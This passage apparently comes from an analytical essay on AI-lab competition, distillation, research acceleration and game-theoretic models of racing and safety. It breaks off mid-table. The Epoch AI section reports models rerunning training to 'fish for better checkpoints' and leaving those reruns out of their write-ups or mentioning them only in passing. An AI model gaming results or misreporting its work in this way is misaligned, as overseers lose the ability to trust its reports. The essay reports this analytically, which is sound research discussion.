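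Distillation is a more direct way to copy. A follower sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. At Opus 5.5's prices, an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 21 cents, so a million of them would cost about $210,000, while Anthropic may be spending $20 billion a year on training. But the follower still needs a good model to start from, and imitation alone is unlikely to take it far past the model it copies. The leading lab can also hide its model's reasoning or close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions.

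An open-weight release saves followers even more, because they can start from the finished model. Grogan notes that OpenAI used less computing to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and got a better model through more training afterwards. If much of a model's ability comes from this later training, a follower can download an open-weight model and spend its money on that stage. However, labs mostly keep their practice tasks for this stage private, so the tasks are harder to copy than published ideas.

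### How far behind are the followers?

The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Amazon released an American alternative, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo completed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which completed 85 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

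How much a gap like this matters depends on how much it costs to catch a failure. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo, and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If software can check the results for free, each completed task costs about $1.18 with Opus and 15 cents with Ergo. If a person has to check every attempt, at $5 per check, Ergo becomes more expensive than Opus, at $7.85 per completed task compared with $7.06.

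### How a rival with few sales can hold down prices

Open-weight models receive only a small share of spending, but they can lower what everyone pays. Suppose a closed model's work is worth $10 to a customer and an open-weight model's is worth $7. Many firms can run the same open-weight model, so competition among them pushes its price down to roughly its cost, say $1. The customer would gain $6 by using it, so the closed lab has to charge less than $4 to win the sale. At $3.99 the lab makes every sale, but without the open-weight model it could have charged almost $10.

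This limit changes as the models improve. If the open-weight model becomes worth $9, the closed lab has to charge less than $2. If the lab then releases a model worth $13, it can charge almost $5. The lab can still be profitable under this limit. If serving the customer costs 60 cents, a price of $4 leaves a margin of 85 percent, which is Palazzolo's figure for Anthropic.

The OECD's price index fell nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, so prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year. They fell sharply for every use, including coding and agents. Further price cuts came in July 2026, around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. We would expect this if followers limit the leaders' prices, but competition among the leaders and cheaper computing would also push prices down, so the timing is only suggestive.

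The OECD points out that customers' bills can rise even when token prices fall, because agents use so many tokens. If the price of a token falls by 80 percent but a task takes 20 times as many tokens, the task costs four times as much.

### Limits on followers

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, but Chinese labs have been able to use them in data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips have required a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to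 advanced chips abroad.

Slower releases would leave Moonshot further behind on average, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Suppose each model is six months behind the leaders when it comes out. Moonshot would then be 6 to 12 months behind if it released a model every six months, and 6 to 18 months behind if it released one a year.

Limits on distillation are harder to enforce, since a follower can spread its questions over many accounts. Cutting off whole groups of users is a blunter method. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns. Whatever its purpose, such an order also prevents foreign labs from openly distilling the models.

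Some American politicians want to restrict the use of Chinese models too. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs' report named Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies that use these models, and said businesses choose them because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

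A ban would weaken the limit on prices. In the example above, a contractor that couldn't use the $1 model might have to pay the closed lab almost $10. An American open-weight model could restore the limit if it were good enough, and Ergo might be good enough for some work.

All these measures protect the leading American labs from Chinese followers, but they do very little to stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from copying one another.

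### Can a lead feed on itself?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people directing each step. Anthropic's researchers wrote in June 2026 that this had not yet happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (Fortune, 2026). Even a partial version could help the leading lab, because it would have the best model to use in its own research.

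Suppose two labs have models with capabilities of 100 and 80, on a scale where every point is worth the same to customers. Each lab's research speed depends on its own model, so each improves its model by a fraction g of its current capability every year. The follower also copies a fraction λ of the gap. Then

next year's gap = (1 + g − λ) × this year's gap.

The gap grows if g is larger than λ and shrinks if λ is larger. The table uses g = 0.5, and its last column applies the logit formula from the first section, with equal prices and m = 20. The leader starts with 73 percent of the market.

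| Fraction of the gap copied each year (λ) | Gap now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Leader's share after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 67.5 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 24 | 28.8 | 34.6 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 63% |

Without copying, the market tips to the leader even though the follower's model more than triples in capability, while fast copying makes the leader lose ground. The same rate of copying is less effective when research is faster. If AI raises g to 1 for both labs, a follower that copies 70 percent of the gap each year falls behind, because the gap grows by 30 percent a year. AI might also help the follower copy faster, which would offset some of this effect.

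With no copying, however, the lead in time stays at about six and a half months in the first row, because the follower goes through the same stages at the same speed. As research accelerates, more progress happens in each of those months, so a lab can stay "only months behind" while losing nearly all its customers. For the lead in months to grow, the leader needs another advantage, such as more money for computing. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which few followers could match.

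The example assumes that customers always want more capability. If most of them need only an adequate model, the leaders can extend their lead without coming to dominate the market.

### Is AI already speeding up research?

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) directly tests whether better models make research faster. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 achieved as much in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single engineering task, whereas much of research is deciding what to try.

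METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) highlights that they saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

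METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. This might suggest that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two other explanations. The scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts after METR's findings. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down substantially. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35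 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their various methods predict that the superhuman researcher will arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these forecasts depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so they are not independent. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4 percent. That error is a reason to expect faster progress than the old model predicted, but also to doubt the precision of the new dates.

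Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI could make a discovery by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a new training method, and gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. In that method, an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training, Epoch found that it achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

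Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left out its own reruns. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still fell short of that paper's results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies on unpublished research questions. Agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

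AI could still speed up research a lot despite these failures. Suppose engineering takes 60 days of a 100-day research project, and choosing and judging ideas takes the other 40. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant engineering would make it only 2.5 times as fast. To go much further, AI has to get better at choosing and judging ideas, which is what Epoch AI tested.

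### What Anthropic tells investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes automated research as essential to its business. The company says that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it can't automate its research. It would have less reason to say this if it were confident in its current lead.

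The prospectus also says Anthropic "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" (reported in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Progress meets the threshold if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold.

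Google reports less progress than Anthropic. Its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to FutureSearch. But Google and Anthropic each set their own thresholds, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic is ahead.

### Models that labs keep for themselves

A lab can make copying harder by not releasing its best model. Followers then can't distil it, but the lab's own researchers can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Staff have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Their reason is safety, but withholding the models could also protect the labs' commercial lead.

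Labs can keep their findings secret too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it was confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals could learn from its methods. The removal also prevents outsiders from fully checking METR's conclusions.

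A lab that keeps a model secret can't earn money by selling it. Since customers move quickly to newer models, a lab that stopped releasing them could soon run short of money for further research. It could avoid this by selling a model just good enough to beat its rivals' while keeping a stronger one for itself. Secrecy also doesn't stop theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself.

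### Telling the two cases apart

If copying is eroding the leaders' advantage, followers should match each new advance faster and faster, and the leaders should have to cut their margins. If automated research is extending that advantage, the gap in capability should grow even while followers stay the same number of months behind. Tests of public models alone could miss a growing gap, because the leaders may be keeping their best models for internal use. Evaluators such as METR could look for one by comparing internal models at several labs, but they would need access to all of them.

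Repeating Epoch AI's test would also help. If new models start to match human discoveries they have never seen, and report their results honestly, AI will be able to speed up the parts of research that still depend on people. A leader with such a model would have a much better chance of pulling away, unless its closest rivals got one at almost the same time.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is early evidence against a runaway lead. METR estimates that Anthropic's research was going about twice as fast as before, yet in September OpenRouter users began spending more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. Either OpenAI's research has also accelerated or the leading labs are still learning from one another quickly.

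A growing gap among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would suggest that being ahead helps a lab get further ahead, because all three can get advanced chips and hire from the same pool of researchers. A growing gap between American and Chinese labs would be weaker evidence, since Chinese labs could fall behind because they lost access to chips, even if AI did nothing to speed up research.

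## Do fewer competing labs mean a slower and safer race?

When labs are within months of one another, a lab that spends a few extra months on testing can lose the lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a lab that delays a release to test it may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. That danger should be smaller with fewer competitors. Researchers have built several mathematical models to check this, and in most of them fewer labs make the race safer. But none of the models uses numbers estimated from the behaviour of real labs, and in some, under certain conditions, the number of labs matters less than other features of the race.

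### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is large, capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does.

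Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the probability of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

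s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

This race is more dangerous when every team can see every other team's capability. The leader then cuts safety only enough to stay ahead of the second team, choosing s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability. The probability of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five, because the top two are usually closer in capability when there are more teams.

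The rule that more teams are worse has one exception, which can occur when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the probability of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. With the same enmity and μ = 1, it rises from 56 to 72 percent. The exception therefore appears where the race is already fairly safe.

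The finding about information has not held up as a general rule. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, labs that learn about their rivals' progress may feel less pressure to rush if they are far apart, but may neglect safety if they are close.

### Racing for something that isn't worth winning

The teams in that model choose how safe to be, but the model doesn't include timing, so it can't show whether fewer teams would be slower. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total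 resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. For example, suppose success is worth $100 billion to the winner and nothing to the loser, while a catastrophe costs both of them $100 billion. If AGI causes a catastrophe 40 percent of the time, the winner gains $20 billion on average. If extra competition raises that risk to 60 percent, the winner loses $20 billion on average. Both firms would then be better off if nobody built AGI, but each still prefers to win because it would lose $60 billion on average if an equally dangerous rival won.

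Dziuda similarly argues in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe will hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, and calls this the "suicide region". Under mutually assured destruction, each side holds back because attacking would lead to its own destruction, but a lab that holds back can still be harmed by a catastrophe its rival causes.

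The critical number also determines whether it is safer for firms to have more resources. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because some of the extra money goes to safety, but raises the risk if there are more.

### How much danger must a month's delay remove?

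In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how hard labs would race depending on how many there are. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Five percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

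Delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, and in Gan's main example a year of their work cuts the danger at every later level by 64 percent. But delay also means spending more months with AI that is already dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net fall in cumulative hazard, H, from one more month of delay. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the usual mathematical constant.

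A lab will accept the month only if V is large enough to make up for what the lab loses by waiting. The calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three labs |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of equal labs | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, the cost of getting profits a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | How much each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning | 0.075 |
| Π | Value of the prize for commercial leadership | 3B |
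| B | What each surviving lab is worth without the prize | B |
| π | The prize's share of the industry's value, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |

Suppose one lab waits an extra month and the others don't. Its development creates 1/N of the industry's danger, so the delay reduces the total by V/N. The lab's chance of surviving to enjoy its profits rises by about the same proportion.

Against this, the lab loses a fraction r of its value because the profits come later. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. Gan uses a logit formula, like the one for market shares in the first section, but with arrival dates in place of product quality. The lab starts with a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay reduces this by about κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying by Π gives the expected loss. The lab's whole expected stake is B + Π/N, so the loss as a fraction of that stake is

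κΠ(N − 1)/N² ÷ (B + Π/N) = κ(N − 1)π/N.

The lab therefore accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the hurdle. If a common rule instead makes every lab wait, no lab loses ground to another, and the labs together count all the danger that the delay removes, so the hurdle is only r. A single lab with no rivals has the same hurdle.

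A racing lab's hurdle is higher for two reasons. The first is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from one lab's speed that falls on others. With three equal labs, two-thirds of the benefit of one lab's caution goes to its rivals. The externality changes r to Nr. The second reason is the contest for the prize, which adds κ(N − 1)π.

| | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
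|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

### What the probabilities depend on

The 75 percent in the table is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose κ so that three labs would spend half of their computing on capability research. Only the figures for other numbers of labs and for the common rule are results, and they depend on these assumptions.

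A common rule reduces the risk by less if the technology is less dangerous. If the probability of catastrophe with three racing labs is 25 percent instead of 75, the rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though the surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff. If the probability with three racing labs is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the labs settle on the research share that Gan assumed.

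The common rule in the table would almost stop capability research, and it is hard to imagine any industry accepting that for years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent, not much lower than the 53 percent for two racing labs.

Gan also estimates how much of the extra danger comes from the contest. Without the contest, the probability of catastrophe with three labs would be 12 percent. If the contest remained but each lab counted all of the danger from its own research, the probability would be 33 percent. The contest and the undercounting multiply each other's effects, because when a lab counts only a third of the danger, the danger must be three times as large to outweigh any given gain from speed. The contest therefore accounts for 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes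 it first, but 39 percent if Gan removes the undercounting first.

Everything in the table also depends on safety researchers learning more during the extra time. If they didn't, V would be negative and delay would only prolong the danger, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would choose to slow down.

### Can one cautious lab slow the others?

A lab that thinks the race is too fast could slow down by itself. The next table shows Gan's calculation of what would happen if one of three labs did so and the other two then chose their best response. All three labs start by spending 50 percent of their computing on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe starts at 75 percent.

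| Cautious lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | If all three labs had to follow | One lab's part of the full reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down only slightly. Even a lab that gives up almost all capability research achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

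If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may not follow. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so a further improvement in its odds is a smaller proportion of what it already expects to get, which is a reason to slow down. But its odds may also be closer to even, so that each month of speed improves them more. In Gan's model, the first effect is stronger only if Π/B is more than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs, Π is the value of the prize and B is the value of each lab's other stake. With two labs this is always true. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times the other stake, and with four, more than eight times. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to slow its rivals when there are fewer labs.

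UChicago Harris describes the other model more hopefully, saying that competitors should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution. But they have to believe the firm, and in Gan's model it would be tempted to break its word. Once all three labs have slowed to the common pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent to them, while each lab's private hurdle is still 8.3 percent. Any of them would gain by secretly speeding up, so a voluntary pledge would not last.

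### What if labs published everything?

Gan finds that if every lab published its capability research immediately, labs would slow to the pace the whole industry would choose under a common rule, even without such a rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would move all the labs forward together, raising the danger and bringing their profits closer in the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to do more research would then weigh the full danger against the full benefit of arriving sooner.

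This is the opposite of the usual worry that openness speeds up research. The result holds because labs in the model want only to arrive first and survive, and a discovery that everyone shares doesn't help any lab arrive first. If a lab could publish six months late, or keep some of its research secret, some of the competition would return. The model also leaves out foreign labs, which could read the published work without showing the same restraint. Labs now keep more of their methods secret to protect their lead, so they are moving away from the conditions the result requires.

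### When more labs don't race harder

In the main calculation, Gan assumes that three labs are no more dangerous in total than two if they all work at the same pace, which means each new lab reduces the danger from the others' research. This isolates the effect of competition, but it is an odd assumption about the technology, since a new lab would bring its own models that could go wrong.

In a variant, Gan instead gives each lab a fixed amount of danger, equal to a third of the original total at a given pace. The hurdle becomes

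3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

With the same numbers as before, this is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 8.0 percent for four. A fourth lab now makes each lab race slightly less hard, because adding labs no longer reduces the share of the danger each one takes into account, and each lab's expected share of the prize shrinks relative to its other business.

Total danger still rises, because more labs could cause an accident. If four labs each worked at the same pace as three, the cumulative hazard would be a third higher and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 84 percent. The small reduction in pace would offset only part of this. Gan found that total risk rose with each extra lab from one to five, although this wouldn't hold for every set of numbers.

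### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have an AI that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its AI now, or test it privately and decide later. Anyone can see whether a released AI turns out to be safe, and the two AIs may share the same flaws, so one firm can learn about its own AI by watching the other's.

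Suppose two firms are developing AIs, with a 55 percent chance that both AIs are unsafe and a 45 percent chance that both are safe. In each period, a safe AI earns $1 billion and an unsafe one costs its maker $1 billion, and firms that are both in the market split these amounts. Releasing now loses $100 million on average, while waiting for a perfect test would lose nothing. But if both AIs are safe, a firm that went first keeps 80 percent of the later market instead of half. That extra 30 percent is worth $135 million on average, so both firms release immediately. This is a race to the bottom because the firms would make more money in total if both waited.

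If going first secures only 65 percent of the later market, the firms may both wait or both release, because each will do what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues describe the outcome in which both release as a race driven by "fear of missing out". At 60 percent, both firms wait.

The opposite problem arises when tests are poor. Suppose that the chance of both AIs being unsafe is 60 percent, that a test catches only three-quarters of unsafe AIs, and that the first firm would keep 60 percent of the later market. Each firm's expected profit over both periods is then:

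| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | $100 million | $40 million |
| Firm waits | $160 million | $69 million |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, because the rival may run the experiment for it. So both firms wait and make $69 million each, though they would have made $100 million each if both had released immediately.

This loss of profit isn't necessarily bad for anyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would do great harm to society, it is usually best if neither firm releases early. Their model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe AI after one period, so it fits faulty products better than a permanent loss of control.

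The same paper shows why a monopoly would not necessarily be safe. Suppose that a safe AI earns its maker $1 billion and benefits the public by another $1 billion, while an accident costs the maker $1 billion in liability and society $10 billion in total. If a monopolist had to decide without testing, it would release an AI with up to a 50 percent chance of being unsafe, but the best limit for society would be 17 percent. Removing the competitor ends the race but doesn't change either limit. The two would match only if the monopolist were liable for $5 billion.

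### Two labs that can respond to each other

The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it for years, but real labs can watch their rivals and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two labs that can choose a new speed at any time, between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g as safety research advances. A disaster is possible only while the more capable lab's capability is above that threshold. Each extra unit of capability raises a lab's profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

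If both labs slow from full speed to g, they can stay at the threshold and avoid the danger. Each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). In the simple case where the hazard above the threshold is constant, there are three possibilities:

| Hazard above the threshold | Possible outcomes from a tie at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
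| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

The upper limit is higher because a leader that slows down alone gives up its own growth without reducing its rival's. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances faster, so that g is 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and labs will pace themselves at much lower levels of danger.

Between the limits, the same two labs can race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do. A merger could help labs stuck in a race, but so could anything that convinced each lab that the other would hold back. This is the best argument in these models against treating the number of labs as decisive.

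Pacing is harder to sustain if labs can hide their strongest models, because a lab can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out and responds. The leading labs reportedly do keep their strongest models to themselves. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but teams in their model choose a level of safety once, so they can use what they know only to judge how much risk to take. Labs that can respond to each other can also use that knowledge to check that a rival is still holding back.

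*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), compares two labs with a monopolist. In its model, a lab that stops can't restart, and the danger ends only when both labs have stopped. A lab has reason to continue while the percentage growth in its profit exceeds the risk it adds. Suppose the annual risk starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points every year. A monopolist would stop after two years if its profit was then growing by 10 percent a year, because the risk would also be 10 percent. Two evenly matched labs might not stop until the tenth year if each could still raise its profit by 50 percent a year then by moving ahead of the other.

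In this model, two labs never stop earlier than a monopolist would. They eventually stop if each sees immediately when the other stops. If that information is delayed long enough, or if each lab doubts that its rival would ever stop, they can race until disaster.

### Is there only one prize?

In most of these models, whoever arrives first gets a large reward. In the actual market so far, falling to second place has been less damaging, since OpenAI kept a large share of business API spending after Anthropic overtook it. If second place stays that valuable, labs have less reason to race, even if there are three or four of them.

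In Gan's model, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three labs, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If early arrival mattered half as much, that would fall to 49 percent. Removing one lab instead would lower it slightly less, to 53 percent. If early arrival mattered twice as much, as it might if AI sped up AI research, the probability with three labs would rise to 81 percent.

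A superstar market could therefore make the race worse even as it reduces the number of labs, because each remaining lab has more to gain from being slightly ahead.

### Which labs disappear?

The effect of losing a lab depends on which lab it is. Suppose that, in the full-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, μ and e are both 1 and three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so it chooses safety of 0.1 and the probability of disaster is 90 percent. If the weakest team leaves, nothing changes. If the leader takes over the second team and its capability stays at 1.0, its lead grows to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40 percent. But if the two weaker teams merge and catch up with the leader, neither remaining team takes any precautions.

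Foreign labs limit what a merger of American labs can achieve. With three American labs and an equally capable foreign one, Gan's hurdle is 10.6 percent. If the three American labs merged, two labs would remain and the hurdle would fall to 5.0 percent, still far above the 0.25 percent for a single lab. Chinese labs are some months behind, which weakens the pressure but doesn't remove it. With Gan's value of κ, a lab six months behind its only rival would still have a 39 percent chance of winning the prize.

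### Safety budgets and merged computing power

Gan holds the safety share constant in the main calculation, so labs can't respond to competition by cutting it. Forcing labs to spend more on safety would lower the risk, but they would offset part of the benefit by going faster. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety instead of 5 percent, Gan finds that three racing labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the computing from customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent.

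The model also assumes that each lab has its own computing power. Going from three labs to two therefore removes a third of the industry's computing, as if one lab had closed and its data centres had gone to another use. In a real merger, the new firm would probably keep both labs' data centres.

If two labs remain and each has 1.5 times as much computing as before, the labs in Gan's model would keep the same pace. They would cut the share of computing they spend on capability research from 11 percent to about 7 percent and use the rest to serve customers. They care about how soon they get through takeoff and how dangerous it is, and extra computing doesn't change the prize or the value of a month at a given pace. If they still spent 11 percent on research, the takeoff period would shorten from about 28 months to 25.

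A lab that could use more computing than it has might not be so restrained. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where resources are scarce, more computing for each firm always brings AGI sooner. The extra computing makes AGI safer only if the merger leaves fewer firms than the critical number.

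## When does competition make products safer?

In most models of the AI race, a lab that takes more care falls behind. But customers may also pay for safety, as they do for good brakes on a car, so a lab that neglects it may lose sales. Competition can therefore make products safer or more dangerous, depending largely on who suffers when something goes wrong.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

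Suppose a company is choosing between two AI agents to manage its records. The cheaper agent makes mistakes that cost the company $50,000 a year on average. The safer one costs $20,000 a year more but cuts those losses to $10,000. The company saves $40,000 by spending $20,000, so it buys the safer agent. A lab that sells only the cheaper one has to improve it or lose the sale. A monopolist would be under less pressure to improve its agent, because the company's only alternative would be to do without one.

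Now suppose both agents manage records equally well, but criminals can use the cheaper one to attack other companies. The customer would have to spend $20,000 to save strangers $40,000. Most customers would buy the cheaper agent, so a lab that paid for safeguards would lose business to one that didn't. A monopolist could add the safeguards and keep most of its customers, but it would have little commercial reason to.

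Some failures harm both customers and other people. An agent that ignores instructions might delete its owner's files and also break into someone else's computer. Customers will pay to prevent such failures, but only up to what those failures would cost them.

### Safety as product quality

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models accidents that hurt the businesses using AI. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. These accidents lead to fines or damage the firms' reputations. The provider does safety training first and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add its own safety training before it competes for customers.

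A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's work, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data increases. The cost would be a with perfect training, and b sets the size of the avoidable accident costs.

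A safer firm has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry, so competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. But they also split the market, so each firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety training. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms whose products are moderately similar, with β equal to 1.

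| Competing firms | Safety training compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Safety training compared with a two-firm market |
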